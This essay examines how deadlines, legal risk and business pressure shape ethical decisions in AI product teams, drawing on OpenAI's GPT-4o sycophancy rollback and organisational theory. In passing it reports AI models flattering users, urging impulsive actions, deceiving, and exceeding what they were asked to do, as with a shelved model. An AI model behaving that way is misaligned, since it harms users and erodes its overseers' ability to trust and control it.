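# Ethical judgement in AI product teams: how deadlines, legal risk and business pressure shape it

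## How a consumer AI release is decided

Companies that run consumer chatbots replace the model behind the product several times a year. Each time, a product team has to decide whether the new version is fit for public use. The team consists of managers, engineers, designers, researchers, and policy and legal staff, who together decide how the product behaves and when it ships. They have a release date to meet, usage targets to hit and lawsuits to avoid, and some of them have far more say than others. Research on how these teams handle ethical questions is recent. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found 161 empirical studies, the earliest from 2019.

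Suppose a new version of a chatbot scores well on the company's tests and the few users who have tried it like it, but an experienced tester who has talked with it for some hours reports that it feels wrong and can't say much more than that. The team must decide whether to ship it or hold the release because of that feeling. OpenAI faced nearly this choice with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It shipped the update and began withdrawing it within days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened and describes the company's release process step by step.

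### Who takes part, and what earns them credit

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which combined interviews with a survey, found that many product managers don't see themselves as the people to decide what is ethical, though they seem the natural choice. They keep up guardrails, meaning they apply the company's existing standards and policies, and leave ethical decisions to others. This works when a policy exists, but if a tester is uneasy about something no policy covers, these managers have nothing to apply.

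The manager does have a metric to improve. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports interviews with people who promote ethics inside technology companies. They repeatedly mentioned "North Star" metrics, the one or two figures (revenue, monthly users) that guide a company's decisions and on which people's jobs depend. According to the paper, advice that would lower engagement needed irrefutable numbers to support it, and without them the default was to keep building. This puts a tester who objects to a release at a disadvantage, because the case for shipping already has figures to support it and the tester has to find some.

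Researchers and engineers train the candidate models. Deng and colleagues found that companies tend to assign these staff to core model development first, which leaves little technical capacity for testing fairness or working out why a model behaves as it does. Designers and user researchers often relay information between the technical staff and everyone else. Lawyers and policy specialists manage the risks to the company.

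Responsible AI (RAI) workers, whatever their job title, find and reduce harms from their company's own systems. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how they struggle to persuade product teams to prioritise fixes, and the informal strategies they fall back on. Some now have their own performance targets, for example for documenting evaluations. But Deng and colleagues also report thin staffing, poor job security, and pushback from leadership when RAI work would cost money or delay a launch.

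### From training to launch

OpenAI's account describes its training process as of May 2025. It starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. Staff first train the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The team must also choose how much each signal counts. Deciding how much weight to give user approval relative to the other signals is an ethical choice, even though it looks like an engineering setting, and the team makes it well before any launch meeting.

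Staff develop many small adjustments in parallel, test each by itself, and combine them into one candidate. Changes that look harmless separately can interact, so the combined model needs its own tests.

OpenAI lists **offline evaluations** first. Before users see a model, OpenAI runs it on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be to people. The scores informed the release decision, but OpenAI did not say they could stop a launch.

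**Spot checks** are sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. OpenAI calls them "vibe checks". Its testers know the Model Spec well, and the company says that taste plays a part in their judgements. The practice is also common elsewhere. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners, most of whom build products on other companies' models. Twelve described doing vibe checks, but only three could explain at all clearly what they did. One, who was building a creative-writing assistant, ran the same prompts for different characters and scored the results in a huge spreadsheet, but still said that the whole process came down to vibes.

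*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) argues that people test models by feel because this captures things benchmarks often miss. It also found that tailoring the prompts and criteria to a particular user can change which model comes out ahead. The tester's unease in the opening case may come from a real fault that no test covers, or from one person's idea of how a chatbot ought to sound. In May 2025, a spot check could inform a launch decision at OpenAI, but the people deciding could overrule it.

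**Safety evaluations** were the only tests OpenAI described as launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result stops a release until somebody resolves it. They mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but its account leaves unclear whether a bad result there would have stopped a release. Its tests for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception served more to track progress over time. For the most capable models, or products that created new risks, OpenAI added checks for whether the model would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weak points. Someone asking a chatbot for marriage advice is not a malicious user, and a model that answers with flattery could pass all of these tests.

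An **A/B test** gives some users the new version and others the old one, and compares their behaviour. OpenAI ran one on a small number of users after its safety checks, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed, 17 collected user feedback, but six doubted that simple ratings were much use. One, who worked on legal research, pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't reveal which of many possible errors occurred. A worse problem arises when a company also trains on the ratings, as OpenAI had started to do. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will do well on a test that counts them, so the test is a poor check on the training.

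The launch decision comes next. In its account, OpenAI writes "we decided" but doesn't name the people or the meeting. It later promised to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch, which suggests that nobody had formally done so before.

The next step is **monitoring**, in which staff watch early use and feedback. If something is wrong, they can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) within hours, or restore the earlier version, which took OpenAI about a day. Being able to reverse a release quickly is a decent argument for shipping under uncertainty, especially since real use exposes faults that nobody had tested for, but it doesn't undo the conversations people have already had.

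### When something goes wrong

Problems that surface after launch reach decision-makers by escalation, in which somebody passes a complaint, a flagged account or a worry to a person with more authority to act on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet American and European rules on advanced AI, lists ways the company learns of problems, including automated monitoring, employee reports, support tickets, and word from regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the teams concerned. Investigators look for the cause and the extent of the damage.

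An incident review is a written account of what happened, why people missed it and what will change. Under the framework, OpenAI may conduct one "if needed", so many incidents could be fixed without a written record of the lessons.

OpenAI's May 2025 account was a review of this kind. In it, OpenAI said it would now treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. An outside commentator, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was stunned that this had not already been the rule.

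In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In May 2025 OpenAI's response to deception was mostly to track it, but sixteen months later deception helped to stop a launch. It is harder to say whether the promise of 2025 made the difference, since a company has stronger reasons to worry about deception in a model that acts on its own for long stretches than in a chat model.

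### Signs of reflective judgement

Reflective judgement means considering the reasons, the people affected and one's own uncertainty before deciding, and being willing to change course. An observer can't see a team do this directly and needs outward signs of it.

When a team takes an ethical concern about a release seriously, someone raises it where the people deciding will hear it. The concern gets time, perhaps another day of testing, or at least more than the last five minutes of a meeting. The decision could go either way, and whoever makes it gives reasons that address the concern. For example, "users liked it" doesn't address the worry that the model is too agreeable.

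The last sign, whether anyone was prepared to call off the launch, is the hardest to check from outside because launches look much the same either way. A track record helps a little. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes trial testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee on OpenAI's board, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Together with the Astra decision, this is evidence that a "no" is possible at OpenAI, but it doesn't show how often a "no" was warranted and not given.

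A team can spend a day investigating a tester's concern, find nothing and ship with a clear conscience. Testers sometimes misjudge. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which the technical staff treated an odd response as a bug while the user was delighted with it.

The outcome of a release is not a reliable sign of how carefully the team decided, because a careless team can get lucky and some faults can't be foreseen. People who judge a decision only by its result tend to see negligence behind every failure and pay little attention to the launches that went well.

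Complying with release procedures is also different from exercising ethical judgement. In spring 2025 a team at OpenAI could have run every required test and learned nothing about sycophancy, because none of the launch tests tracked it. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners feared that a lack of time and staff was turning their own procedures into box-ticking. Rules can still help, for example by requiring a named person to approve the model's behaviour, so that the tester has somebody to talk to.

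### What presses on the decision

**Release cycles** limit how much time a team can spend on an ethical concern. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. In September 2026 it launched GPT-6 Astra and then the Sol and Luna models. Gangwar (2026) called that pace "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Responsible AI (RAI) staff often have to work within the timelines and budgets that model developers or feature teams set, and some told researchers that they could manage only surface-level checks for bias. In principle, a fast cycle could also make it easier to hold a version back, because the next one would follow soon.

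**Legal risk** can help staff win support for responsible AI work, but it also draws attention to the concerns that the law already covers. Staff who want support often cite regulation, and this works best in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Four surveys in the review by Deng and colleagues asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns, and privacy came first each time, which is consistent with the strength of privacy law. No comparable body of law covers chatbots that agree too readily with users.

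**Business pressure** comes from the metrics described above and from financial concerns. It is worse at startups than at large firms, because startups put survival first and rarely have a dedicated responsible AI team.

**Incentives, tools and governance** can each ease these pressures or add to them. In the survey behind *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, leadership commitment, principles and policies were associated with most responsible practices, but expensive collective practices, such as auditing and adversarial testing, depended on incentives. Tools can reveal a problem without showing the team how to fix it. Van der Maden and colleagues describe people who collect evaluation results but can't tell whether the fault lies in the prompt, the document retrieval or the model. Tools can also be misused, as when practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit and picked from the results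 to justify a model.

Governance rules determine who can block a release and on what grounds. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the risks it covers are severe, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A tester's unease about a model's tone falls far below that threshold, so the tester has to rely on the company's less formal promises about behaviour.

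### Kinds of evidence

Several of the sources below overrepresent failures, because restraint is documented much less. A team that quietly held a launch for a week after a tester's complaint will seldom appear in a lawsuit or a public review.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | How an organisation might shape its members' judgement | Easy to fit to almost any case afterwards |
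| Experiments | Whether a pressure causes a change in behaviour | Small artificial tasks, seldom with real product teams |
| Interviews and surveys | What staff notice, fear and try | Self-report, often from people who already care about the subject |
| Studies of tools | Whether teams can and will use a checklist or toolkit | Use of a tool may change no launch |
| Incident reviews | The order of events and the company's own reasons | The company writes about itself, knowing how things ended |
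| Escalation cases | How a complaint moved, and who acted on it | The public mostly hears of those that ended badly |
| Legal records | Internal messages and sworn testimony | Opposing lawyers select what comes out |
| Company changes | Who holds formal power to delay or stop a release | Power on paper may go unused |

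## Theories of how organisations shape ethical judgement

A team that releases a product despite a tester's objection may have taken a reasonable risk, or it may have stopped thinking about the objection. Five theories from psychology and sociology try to explain how people with ordinary consciences stop thinking about such concerns. The theories originally dealt with schools, chemical companies, soldiers and a space shuttle, so applying them to a chatbot launch is an extrapolation.

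### Ethical fading

Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, argued that people often act in their own interest while falsely believing that they kept to their principles. Through this self-deception, they stop seeing the ethical side of a decision and see only a business, legal or technical question, which they can answer with a clear conscience. In a passage that González Vicencio quotes in reading notes on the paper, Tenbrunsel and Messick say that the usual picture of corporate wrongdoing is misplaced. In that picture, an executive weighs ethics against profit and picks profit.

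"Ethical Fading: The Role of Self-Deception in Unethical Behavior" (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) describes four things that help people hide the ethical side of a decision from themselves. The most familiar is euphemism, and product teams have many, such as "warmer" for a model that flatters and "edge case" for a person it harmed. The second is the slippery slope, where each step seems only slightly different from the one before. Third, people misjudge causes, so a team may blame the user for a bad conversation when its own training choices contributed. Fourth, people can't step outside their own point of view, and a product manager's point of view includes a target and a deadline.

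Notre Dame News, reporting on Tenbrunsel's later work, describes three phases in which people predict that they will behave ethically, then don't, then remember that they did. Ethical Systems' *Ethical Fading* (2020) explains this with a "should" self, which makes the predictions, and a "want" self, which often prevails at the moment of decision. For example, a team could agree in March to delay a release if a senior tester had a serious doubt, then discuss only whether the numbers are good enough at the launch meeting in April. If its members later remember weighing the tester's doubt, interviews with them will make the team look more careful than it was.

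Tenbrunsel and Messick expected ethics training to have limited effect because it ignores self-deception, which can hide the ethical side of a decision. A manager who has learned to reason well about dilemmas won't use that skill in a meeting where nobody notices one.

The GPT-4o launch only partly fits this theory. By OpenAI's account, the team considered the testers' doubts but treated them as weak evidence compared with the good test results. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone asking at that point how an over-agreeable model might affect a person in distress.

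### Moral disengagement

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) started from the idea that people mostly behave well because they expect to reproach themselves if they don't. But this self-reproach isn't automatic, and Bandura described eight ways people avoid it without changing their moral standards.

| Mechanism | An example from Bandura | An invented version from a launch meeting |
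|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | A gun-trade executive presents deadlier pistols as better self-defence | "Lonely people need a model that's on their side" |
| Euphemistic labelling | The nuclear industry calls a reactor accident a "normal aberration" | "It's just warmer" |
| Advantageous comparison | An arms dealer compares himself with the makers of napalm | "Have you seen what our competitors ship?" |
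| Displacement of responsibility | Prison-camp staff say that they followed orders | "Leadership set the date" |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Makers, shippers and licensers of weapons each do one respectable job | "Every team signed off its own part" |
| Disregarding or distorting consequences | Tobacco companies dispute that nicotine is addictive | "That's three anecdotes" |
| Dehumanisation | Nations at war portray their enemies as beasts | "It's 0.1% of sessions" |
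| Attribution of blame | Attackers say that their victims provoked them | "We tell people not to rely on it" |

Any of the lines in the right-hand column might be true. Competitors may in fact be worse, and three anecdotes may not be evidence of a wider problem. An observer can use Bandura's list to find possible excuses, but not to distinguish them from good reasons.

Large organisations make several of these mechanisms easy. Bandura argued that once a job becomes a routine part of a larger whole, people focus on doing it efficiently and stop considering whether it is right. He thought disengagement was easiest for intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor face the harm. In a product team, that might be a manager who passes down a release date from the executives and never reads a support ticket. People at the top disengage differently, by not asking obvious questions.

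The more hopeful half of Bandura's paper concerns people who refuse to cause harm. In Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority told participants to give somebody electric shocks, and most refused when they had to inflict the pain in person and could see the suffering. If the same holds for product teams, a team that reads whole conversations with upset users would probably judge a release differently from one that reads a satisfaction score. It is far from certain that it does, because Bandura drew mostly on war, terrorism and electric shocks, where the harm is plain, and it is often unclear whether an agreeable chatbot has hurt anyone.

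Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical Fading*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, describes moral disengagement and ethical fading as similar. Both involve euphemism and a gradual slide into worse conduct. But someone who disengages has some idea of the harm and explains it away, whereas in pure fading the person never considers the harm.

### Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger exploded on 28 January 1986. In the hours before launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which had built the booster rockets, warned that cold weather endangered the rockets' rubber seals, called O-rings (Hond, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, 2025). The official inquiry and the press concluded that NASA managers, pressed by schedule and budget, had knowingly overruled the engineers. Vaughan rejected this view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after a ten-year study. She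 concluded that the decision to launch was a disastrous mistake and that nobody had committed misconduct.

The space shuttle's O-rings had given trouble on earlier flights. Each time, engineers found the cause and fixed it, for instance with heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle returned safely. NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers objected to launching Challenger in the cold, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, and the earlier safe returns weakened their case. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from a safety norm so often that the departure becomes ordinary. Vaughan also blamed the lack of shared knowledge between separate parts of NASA.

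In a product team, this requires a series of releases. Suppose a company's test allows a model to flatter users in at most 5% of answers. One version scores 6%. The team investigates, finds nothing alarming, releases it and gets no complaints. The next version scores 7%, which is close to the 6% the team already accepted. A few releases later, the model flatters users in 10% of answers, although nobody proposed that at any meeting.

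A team that has correctly learned that a flaw is harmless will behave in much the same way. Engineers routinely accept anomalies, and most never hurt anybody. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April 2025 update. The team may have grown used to a known problem, but showing this would require the test results and arguments from each earlier update.

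### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many departments, policies and procedures to gain legitimacy, even when these seem to have little to do with their daily work. An organisation with the offices and rules that society expects finds it easier to attract money and support, whether or not those offices and rules improve what it produces. But following every rule closely would often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps its formal structure while working differently in practice. Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling.

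The gap lasts because few people look at it. Managers delegate to professionals with little oversight. Goals become vague. Hospitals, for example, aim to treat patients, which is easy to confirm, and try to ignore their cure rates. Inspections become ceremonial, because a serious one would only put the inconsistencies on record. People inside and outside the organisation assume good faith, avoid awkward questions and overlook anomalies. Meyer and Rowan called this the logic of confidence.

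Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to control work more tightly where outsiders can easily judge the output. An AI company can measure speed, cost and monthly users every day, but it can't easily measure whether its chatbot is good for people, so its ethics work should decouple from its formal policies sooner than its engineering does. Meyer and Rowan also expected organisations in the same industry to have similar formal structures and very different practices. If they were right, comparing AI companies' published principles will reveal very little about how the companies behave.

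OpenAI had such a gap between policy and practice in April 2025. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model, but neither had yet led to a launch test for the problem. This may be innocent, since every new policy runs ahead of practice for a while, so the gap supports the theory only if it persists. Meyer and Rowan listed promises of reform among the ways of handling such a gap, and noted that these promises make existing arrangements look illegitimate. OpenAI's published list of improvements had that effect, but it also gave outsiders something to check.

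Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses the term "ethics suppression" to mean that formal oversight exists but has little influence on decisions. The term draws on both fading and decoupling.

### Managers' moral rules

Staff who don't follow the official rules must be following others. The sociologist Robert Jackall studied these other rules, which he calls "moral rules-in-use", among managers at a chemical company, a textile firm and a public relations firm. In *Moral Mazes Redux*, Jackall (2009) says he was asking how bureaucracy shapes moral consciousness.

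Robert Jackall told Laroche (2006) that people in corporations look up and around for cues on what to think and how to behave, and that they do so willingly because they want to get ahead. Their bosses expect immediate results, he said, so they think in the short term; one manager told him, "Our horizon is today's lunch." He added that nobody tracks credit or blame, and both go to whoever happens to be there when something good or bad occurs. alper's *Moral Mazes by Robert Jackall*, a blogger's selection of passages from Jackall's book, quotes a lawyer as saying that people in high positions have never stayed anywhere long enough for their problems to catch up with them.

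Jackall (1988), in *Moral mazes*, also described how superiors avoid guilty knowledge. A boss asks for a subordinate's best thinking and sends it back with "I think you can do better than that" until it matches the solution the boss already had. The boss gets the result without learning the details of how it was achieved. When a new production process failed at a cost of about $50 million, the researchers blamed the engineers for executing the idea badly, and the engineers blamed the researchers for the idea.

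On this theory, a product manager who hears that a tester is uneasy will want to know what the vice-president thinks. If the vice-president wants to launch, the manager will ask the tester for more data. A code of ethics won't change that, and Jackall pointed out that Enron had an elaborate one. He saw no necessary connection between a company's public statements of virtue and the rules its managers follow day to day. But people who take their cues from above should also become more careful if their superiors clearly want them to.

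The firms Jackall studied may differ from AI companies in important ways. Software companies usually record who changed what and when, so blame may be easier to trace than in a chemical company. His main fieldwork was in steep hierarchies, but conversations with people in flatter organisations led him to suspect that personal ties matter even more there.

### The case for deadlines and accountability

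Pressure can also help judgement, although these theories make it look like a threat. A deadline makes someone decide about a worry that could otherwise circulate among committees for months. Jackall himself described an organisation whose chief executive kept setting up committees, praised their reports and moved on to the next crisis, while most of the recommendations came to nothing. A deadline might have forced a decision on them. Delaying a release also leaves users with any faults in the old version. These are good reasons to set a deadline, but much weaker reasons to keep to it when a serious doubt arises the day before.

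Theories of accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to somebody, are more developed. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it, or increases it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, had proposed an explanation, and an experiment with 325 people supported it. People who know their audience's views save effort by agreeing with them. People who don't know those views, and haven't yet committed themselves to a position, try to anticipate objections, which makes their thinking more flexible and self-critical. People who have already committed themselves put most of their effort into defending their position.

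Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel bound to defend what they said before.

For a launch, this means the manager should explain their reasoning before deciding, to a reviewer whose opinion nobody can guess. A manager who reports to a vice-president who obviously wants to ship will mostly agree with them, and one who is asked for reasons only afterwards will mostly defend the decision. OpenAI publicly admitted that it had made the wrong call, which is a partial counterexample, although by then it had withdrawn the update and had little left to defend.

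People's judgement also depends on whether they must answer for how they decided (process accountability) or for how things turned out (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists experiments in which process accountability made people search for information more thoroughly, estimate probabilities better and invest less in projects that were already failing. One explanation is that people who know a defensible method will protect them feel less stress about the result and so think less rigidly. Process accountability suits decisions about releases because their outcomes depend partly on luck.

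Patil and colleagues doubt that the results transfer easily to organisations. Most of the experiments left participants unsure what their evaluators would count as a good process, so they had to work out the most defensible one. In a company, everyone knows what the reviewers accept and can supply it. Process accountability can then become the kind of ceremony that Meyer and Rowan described. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with advertising agency staff, found that accountability could lead them to give more weight to what the people they answered to would accept than to what was most accurate.

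Patil and colleagues also cite a study in which outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that require holistic judgement. Deciding whether a model seems wrong is arguably such a task, so requiring testers to document every step might make them worse at it.

### Learning by release

The best argument for releasing a model despite doubts is that some harms can only be found through public use. A few experienced testers can't reproduce everything the public will do with a model. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and understand what matters most to users. Its best example is that by spring 2025 many people had turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Staff could have guessed this would happen, but they couldn't have confirmed it without seeing how people used the product.

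The reply is that the company learns from mistakes that harm its users. OpenAI said its April update could validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. It hadn't announced the update in advance, so people had those conversations without knowing that anything had changed. OpenAI learned something useful from this, but without users' consent.

Teams also learn less from a release than they might hope, because a lack of complaints can mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody measured the right thing. Testers were uneasy about the sycophantic model before its launch, but real users liked it in the A/B test. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had concluded from repeated shuttle flights that it could tolerate the problems with the O-rings.

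As a compromise, OpenAI has proposed an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which users can opt in to test a model before launch. This would keep much of the benefit and let the people who take the risk agree to it. But volunteers may not resemble the people most at risk, since someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for a trial.

### Illustration: who pays for ignoring a warning

This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units. A tester's warning is right with probability p. If it is right and the team ships anyway, the harm is H. The loss from waiting to fix the problem is D. The team bears a share s of the harm through complaints, extra work and embarrassment. Users and the rest of the organisation bear the remainder.

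Shipping has an expected cost of p × H, so the organisation and its users together do better by waiting if

p × H > D.

The team expects to bear only its share of that harm. Assume that it feels the whole cost of the delay. Then it gains by waiting only if

p × s × H > D.

Suppose shipping now has a probability p = 0.1 of causing harm H = 20, waiting causes a loss D = 1, and the team bears a share s = 0.25 of any harm. The expected harm is 0.1 × 20 = 2, twice the loss from waiting, so the organisation and users together should want to wait. The team's share of the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 0.5, half the loss from waiting, so the team does better by shipping, even if everyone understands the risk and is honest about it.

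With the same H, D and s, the interests diverge when p, the probability that the warning is right, is between 0.05 and 0.2. Everyone gains by shipping below that range and by waiting above it. A tester's vague unease often falls within the range. At p = 0.1, the team would want to wait only if it bore more than half of the harm.

Shipping can also be the better choice under the same calculation. If a quick rollback cuts the harm (H) from 20 to 8, the expected harm is 0.8 and shipping is better for everybody. It is also better for everybody if H stays at 20 but a delay would uncover the fault only 40% of the time.

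The model leaves out conscience, and many people would hate to have hurt a stranger even if it never affected their job. It leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which can hurt the company years later. It also omits the value of what the team learns from a release and of the improvements users miss during a delay. A single figure for H doesn't show whether a thousand people suffered slightly or one person suffered terribly. In practice, nobody knows p. The tester and the manager will put in different numbers, and the manager usually makes the final decision.

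### Telling the theories apart

Jackall's managers come closest to making the team's calculation, but their share of the harm shrinks every time they change jobs. Normalisation lowers p, because after several releases without incident the team sincerely believes that a warning is less likely to be right. People who morally disengage play down the harm or their own part in it. In ethical fading, nobody discusses the harm, and the team compares the cost of a delay with a test score. Under decoupling, a written policy could require the whole calculation, but the team could launch without anyone looking at the result.

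A bad launch is consistent with all of these theories, and more than one could apply to the same meeting. Messages and test results from before the launch would distinguish between them better than the outcome does.

| Theory | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical fading | Staff discuss only metrics, dates and liability before launch | Staff name the harm to users and ship anyway |
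| Moral disengagement | Staff name the harm and excuse it, and those furthest from users do so most | Excuses are equally common among staff who read users' conversations |
| Normalisation of deviance | Limits loosen release by release, and staff cite earlier quiet launches | The first release to exceed a limit is the one that goes wrong |
| Decoupling | Reviews take place on schedule and no result ever changes a launch | Launches regularly change after a bad review |
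| Managers' moral rules | Opinions shift when the boss's view becomes known, with no new evidence | Staff press objections that the boss dislikes and still win promotion |

A company could also test some of these theories on itself by putting the question "who could this hurt?" on the agenda of half its launch meetings and comparing the decisions. If the question alone leads teams to hold more releases, they had probably been overlooking the harm, as Tenbrunsel and Messick would expect. If teams hold more releases only after a senior executive visibly holds one, Jackall's explanation fits better.

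## Experiments on time pressure, incentives and codes of ethics

Companies seldom run experiments on their own launch meetings. Only two of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed were controlled experiments. The trial of Farsight, a tool that alerts people building AI applications to possible harms, measured whether they noticed harms, not what they shipped. Most of the experimental evidence on pressure and ethics therefore comes from people who don't build AI products, most of them students.

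### Hurry and helping

In December 1970, students at Princeton Theological Seminary prepared a short talk and walked to the next building to record it. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked some of them to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after two religious officials pass him by. The others spoke about which jobs suit seminary students. Before each student left, an assistant told him that he was late, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. The man was working for the researchers and didn't know which group each student was in.

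Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who thought they were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and several students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

The analysis covered only 40 students, and the percentages represent five of eight, ten of 22 and one of ten. Two more helpers among the late students would have tripled their rate, so the size of the effect is very uncertain even though the effect of hurry was statistically significant. The result for the sermon is also uncertain. Of the students with the parable on their minds, 53% helped, against 29% of the others, and a larger study might have found that this gap was real, so the experiment is poor evidence that thinking about ethics has no effect.

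The interviews afterwards are more useful for understanding a launch meeting. Almost all the students remembered a man who might have needed help, but some said they hadn't seen an ethical decision at the time, which is close to ethical fading. Others arrived looking anxious and seemed to have decided not to stop. Darley and Batson pointed out that these students were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them, and thought that the conflict between stopping for the man and getting to that person explained their behaviour better than callousness did. A product manager with a launch date also has people waiting, such as marketing staff and business partners. If the same conflict affects product managers, a boss could do more good by allowing the team to be late than by giving a talk on ethics.

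### Lying against the clock

Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, studied whether time pressure makes people lie. Students rolled a die under a paper cup, looked at it through a small hole in the top, and reported the number. A higher number meant more money, although the researchers paid only a random selection of students. Only the student could see the die, so nobody could check any one report. But honest reports should average about 3.5, so a group with a much higher average probably contains some liars.

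In the first experiment, students rolled a die three times and had to report the first roll, so they often saw a higher number than the one they were supposed to give. In the second, they rolled once. Some students had a time limit (20 seconds in the first experiment, eight in the second) and the rest had none. In both experiments, the students with a limit reported higher numbers. In the second, those without a limit showed no sign of lying. Shalvi and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to serve themselves, and that they resist it when they have time to think and no excuse for lying.

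Foerster, Pfister and colleagues (2013) argued instead, in *Honesty saves time (and justifications)*, that honesty is the faster response. In *Honesty requires time* (2013), Shalvi's team replied that these critics had changed the experiment too much for a fair comparison, for example by using an eight-sided die and having the same people report repeatedly. Shalvi's team also counted the critics' data as support for their own view, because people had lied at the start of the session but not after a break.

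In *Does Honesty Require Time?*, Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated the second experiment from the 2012 study twice, with larger samples and plans registered in advance, and did not find more cheating under time pressure either time. Their first attempt tested many people at once, which the original had not done, so they ran another with small groups. The data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure had no effect than if it had one in the first attempt, and about ten times more likely in the second. They also reanalysed the 2012 results and found that the evidence had been weak.

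Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, moved the task online, where they could record every roll and identify each liar. They also found no effect, but their time pressure was mild. People with a 13-second limit took 10.4 seconds on average, and people with no limit took only 14.1.

| Experiment | People analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shalvi and colleagues, three rolls | 72 | Average report of 4.56 with a time limit, 3.87 without |
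| Shalvi and colleagues, one roll | 72 | Average report of 4.38 with a time limit, 3.42 without |
| Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, large groups | 428 | Correlation of 0.05 between time pressure and cheating |
| Van der Cruyssen and colleagues, small groups | 297 | Correlation of 0.03 between time pressure and cheating |
| Cheng and colleagues, online | 764 | 27% cheated with a time limit, 25% without |

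Cheng and colleagues also tested an idea that might have reconciled the conflicting studies. A 2019 meta-analysis found that quick, intuitive decisions led more people to cheat when the loser was something abstract, such as a research budget, but not when the loser was a particular person. The new experiment didn't support this. People cheated more when they believed their winnings came out of another player's pay (30%, against 22% when they played alone), perhaps because they saw the task as a contest. This fits poorly with Bandura's view that people hold back when they can see who gets hurt, but a rival whom players can't see and who loses only a few yuan is very different from a distressed user.

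### Targets and near misses

Release dates usually come with targets, which may tempt people to act unethically even when nobody is rushing them. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds of making words from seven letters. They told one group to do its best. A second group had a goal of nine words per round, set at the 90th percentile of an earlier trial. A third had the same goal and earned $2 for each round in which they met it.

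The students then marked their own work with a dictionary, recorded whether they had made nine valid words in each round, and put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. They believed nobody could compare the two, but the researchers had given each student a unique set of letters in a final round, which let them match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

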